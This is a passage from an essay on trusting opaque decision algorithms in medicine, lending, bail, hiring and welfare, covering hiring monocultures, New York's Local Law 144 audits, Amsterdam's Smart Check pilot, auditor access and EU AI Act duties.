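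Opacity makes this hard to check. Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, and someone who does not know what a model uses cannot tell which differences matter. A chest X-ray from another hospital looks like any other to a doctor, but it could be very different for the networks that learned to read the markings on X-rays.

The reliabilist answer is to test the system where it will be used. A hospital could run a diagnostic program alongside its doctors for several months and compare the results before acting on any of them. Such testing works well for common kinds of patients. It helps less when a bank assesses an applicant whose whole credit history is in another country, since the bank may have seen only a handful of people like her.

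Vandenburgh thinks that even a reliable system may not deserve trust, because its users must be able to know that its output is correct. Suppose a bus has caused an accident and the Blue Bus company runs 80 percent of the buses in town. Blaming the company would be right four times out of five, but most people think a court should not hold it liable on that evidence alone, because the figure has no direct connection with this accident. A diagnosis based on how the patient stood for the X-ray has a similar defect. Vandenburgh therefore requires that the output could not easily have been wrong. One test is to combine healthy lungs with the background of a Covid patient's image and see whether the model still gets the answer right.

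The requirement is reasonable for a diagnosis, since the patient either already has the disease or does not. It is too strict for lending if it requires a bank to know whether an applicant will repay, because no loan officer knows that either. The bank can at most know her risk and that the estimate rests on facts relevant to repayment.

### Changed conditions and deliberate attacks

Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that recognises Covid but mistakes SARS for it. If a hospital sees 99 Covid patients for every SARS patient, 99 percent of the model's Covid diagnoses among these patients will be right. If SARS becomes as common as Covid, half will be wrong, although the model has not changed. A deployer can watch for gradual shifts like this by continuing to check results.

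A model that performed well in testing can suddenly fail when it is attacked. Reliabilists reply that this matters only where an attack is likely. Vandenburgh points out that someone could also fool a zoo visitor by painting mules to look like zebras, yet people can normally know a zebra when they see one. On this view, a hospital that can keep outsiders away from its images does not need a model that withstands every possible attack.

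The reply works only if the deployer measures how likely an attack is among the outputs it acts on. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, ten of them use a trick that always works, and the employer shortlists 20. Only 1 percent of the applications are attacks, but they make up half the shortlist. An employer that accepts documents from strangers cannot keep attackers out as a hospital can, so it has to test the system by having people try to fool it.

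### Finding the errors

Many errors stay hidden because nobody observes what would have happened under a different decision. A bank could find some of its wrongful refusals by lending to a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects. In the example from Wattenberg and colleagues, a repaid loan earned $300 and a default cost $700, so 100 loans to people with a 40 percent risk of default would cost the bank about $10,000 on average. That may be a fair price for learning whether the model's estimates are right.

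The experiment would show how often the model is wrong, but it would not help a rejected applicant outside the sample. She needs a reason she can dispute, and an opaque system may not provide one. Reliabilists can reply that explanations might mislead her too, and Grote and colleagues note that someone would also have to establish the reliability of the explanation tools. A better substitute would be an appeal to a person who reads the file afresh and has the authority to change the decision.

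Grote and colleagues also object that two of Durán and Formanek's grounds, expert judgement and a history of use, depend on a field having settled standards for using the system. Judges have no such standards for risk scores, since people still dispute how much weight a score should get. Durán and Formanek's argument is therefore stronger for a program that reads scans in a well-run hospital than for one that helps decide whom to jail.

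### The comparison with human deciders

Judges and loan officers can also be prejudiced or deceived, and the reasons they give may not be their real ones. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm's output should be justified in the way people justify their actions to one another, and that exposing the algorithm's internal workings is seldom the best way to do this.

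Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises and rejects it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is true, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is doubtful. If two hospitals are equally dirty, patients can reasonably ask both to clean up, and they can expect more of the one that is easier to clean. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

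The comparison also tends to be between software and a single person, but institutions make most important decisions about people. A bank has written lending rules, supervisors and a complaints office, partly because nobody fully trusts the judgement of individual loan officers. A model that replaces the officer but leaves those protections in place is easier to justify than one that replaces the protections too.

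The evidence from bail decisions favours algorithms on accuracy. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would miss a court date if released. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore take the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm choose which of them to jail, and compare the results with those of stricter judges.

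Judges had released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released missed a court date. In a simulation, following the algorithm could either reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent without more missed dates. The researchers found that the algorithm could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

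These figures are for an algorithm that makes every decision. In real courts judges can overrule it, and they may do so in the wrong cases. Still, the study is a serious objection to rejecting a risk score simply because it is biased or opaque, since the alternative may be a judge who jails more people for no benefit.

### One system in place of many people

Human decision-makers make different mistakes from one another, an advantage that a comparison of accuracy misses. Creel and Hellman imagine a manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces. They argue that this arbitrary rule does not in itself wrong anyone, since employers have no general duty to avoid arbitrary ways of choosing. But if one system replaces a thousand managers, its quirks can shut the same person out of a large part of the job market, even when the system meets every standard test of fairness between groups.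 They propose making decisions less uniform, for example by building some randomness into the system.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested the worry on records of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought, and models trained on the play of current employees scored the results. Forty-two of these models were each used by more than one company, so an applicant who failed at one company automatically failed at any other that used the same model. Pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against her at several employers. On average, the models recommended against 41.8 percent of applications, and a human was then unlikely to look at them.

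Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent got a negative recommendation every time. If the ten decisions had been independent, each with the average 41.8 percent chance of a negative recommendation, this would have happened to about one person in 6,000. The researchers also ran every applicant through every model and found that each would have been recommended by at least one. But applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

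In the field experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, by contrast, human employers' rejections closely matched the pattern expected from independent decisions. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of algorithms, because researchers design such applications to be similar in quality. Some real applicants are weaker than others, and human recruiters would often reject them too.

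*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) focuses on who ends up with a job rather than who passes the screening. If 100 firms have one job each and 150 people apply, 50 people will be left without a job however the firms choose. A shared ranking changes which 50 people miss out. If the ranking measures ability well, they are the 50 weakest applicants, which may be no worse than leaving it to chance. Creel and Hellman's objection is strongest when the ranking partly measures a quirk, because the same unlucky people then miss out every time.

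Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) describes earlier research in which employers used different language models and every model still rejected some of the same applicants. It also cites evidence that post-training on human feedback makes models' outputs more alike.

### New York's hiring audits

An applicant cannot test an employer's software, so some governments require someone else to do it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool. The auditor groups applicants by sex, by race and by the two combined, then divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group.

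Checking a model for bias by sex and by race separately can miss a disparity that appears when the two are combined. In the comparison of hiring models by Anzenberg and colleagues, DeepSeek R1's lowest impact ratio was 0.850 by sex and 0.809 by race, both above the 0.8 threshold below which American regulators see a warning sign. For sex and race together, its lowest ratio was 0.620.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and in practice lets employers decide whether theirs qualify. An employer with an unfavourable audit can also conclude that the law does not apply to it. An applicant who finds no report cannot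 tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law.

Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

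Even full compliance would leave gaps, because the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require evidence that a tool picks good employees. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, which can hide bias in particular jobs. At pymetrics, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions had both a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions, although pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model.

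### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's attempt is a better test of what good intentions can achieve. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city wanted to identify welfare applications that needed investigation for errors or fraud, while investigating fewer people and treating groups more equally than its caseworkers did. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The developers chose a kind of model that people can read, trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

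The first version of the model wrongly flagged people of non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers gave some training cases more weight, and the gap shrank in tests. The city then tried the model for three months on nearly 1,600 real applications. In that trial, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also marked more applications for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the ones that warranted it. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000.

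A pilot of that size includes few wrongly flagged people in each group, so some of the reversal may have been chance. But the city had set its goals in advance and had agreed to stop if the model missed them. The pilot was therefore useful, because it showed that the success rate from the tests did not carry over to new applicants before the city relied on the model. It could not resolve the recipients' objection that the city should not be scoring them for suspicion at all.

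### What auditors need to see

Both cases raise the question of what an auditor must be able to examine. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) distinguish audits of a system's rationale, its code and its effects. New York's law requires only an audit of effects, and only a partial one. Mökander and colleagues add that most serious failures come from flawed requirements, which a search for coding errors will miss. The health algorithm, for instance, worked as its developers had specified.

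Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only submit inputs and observe outputs will miss too much. No one can try every input, and a developer could prepare a system for the tests the developer expects. Auditors who can see the weights and internal activations can calculate attacks directly instead of guessing, and look for information the outputs do not reveal. Karvonen and Marks needed this access to edit the representation of race inside hiring models. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, training data and the developer's own test results, which would show what label the developer chose and why.

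Companies object that giving auditors full access to a model could expose trade secrets or let someone steal it. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their tests through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, under a legal duty of confidentiality. Full access is easiest to justify when auditors are testing for vulnerability to attack or looking for hidden flaws. When they are testing for bias, good records of outcomes may be more useful than the model's weights, as they were in the audits of COMPAS and the health algorithm.

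### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on those who supply or use "high-risk" systems, including many for hiring, credit and policing. Several of its articles correspond closely to the premises of the reliability argument.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 10 (data) | Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and developers must look for biases and address them |
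| 13 (transparency) | Deployers must be able to interpret the output, and must get instructions that state the system's accuracy and its limits |
| 15 (robustness) | The system must be suitably accurate and resist attempts to manipulate it, including data poisoning and adversarial examples |
| 86 (explanation) | A person whom a decision seriously affects may ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were |

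Article 13 protects the bank that buys a model, but only Article 86 gives an applicant the bank refuses a right to an explanation. The term "sufficiently representative" sets no minimum number of people from a minority group for the tests, and Article 15 does not specify how strong an attack a system must withstand.

Technical standards are supposed to supply some of these details, but they are late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that an amendment delays the duties for high-risk systems, which will give the standards committee time to finish. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems for uses such as employment and credit now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August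 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment gives organisations a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This removes one obstacle to auditing, because comparing error rates by race requires data on people's race.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in Chapter III. A lender might therefore argue that an applicant has no right to an explanation under the Act until December 2027. The applicant could still rely on the data protection rules that the EU Court of Justice applied in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, if the decision was automated.
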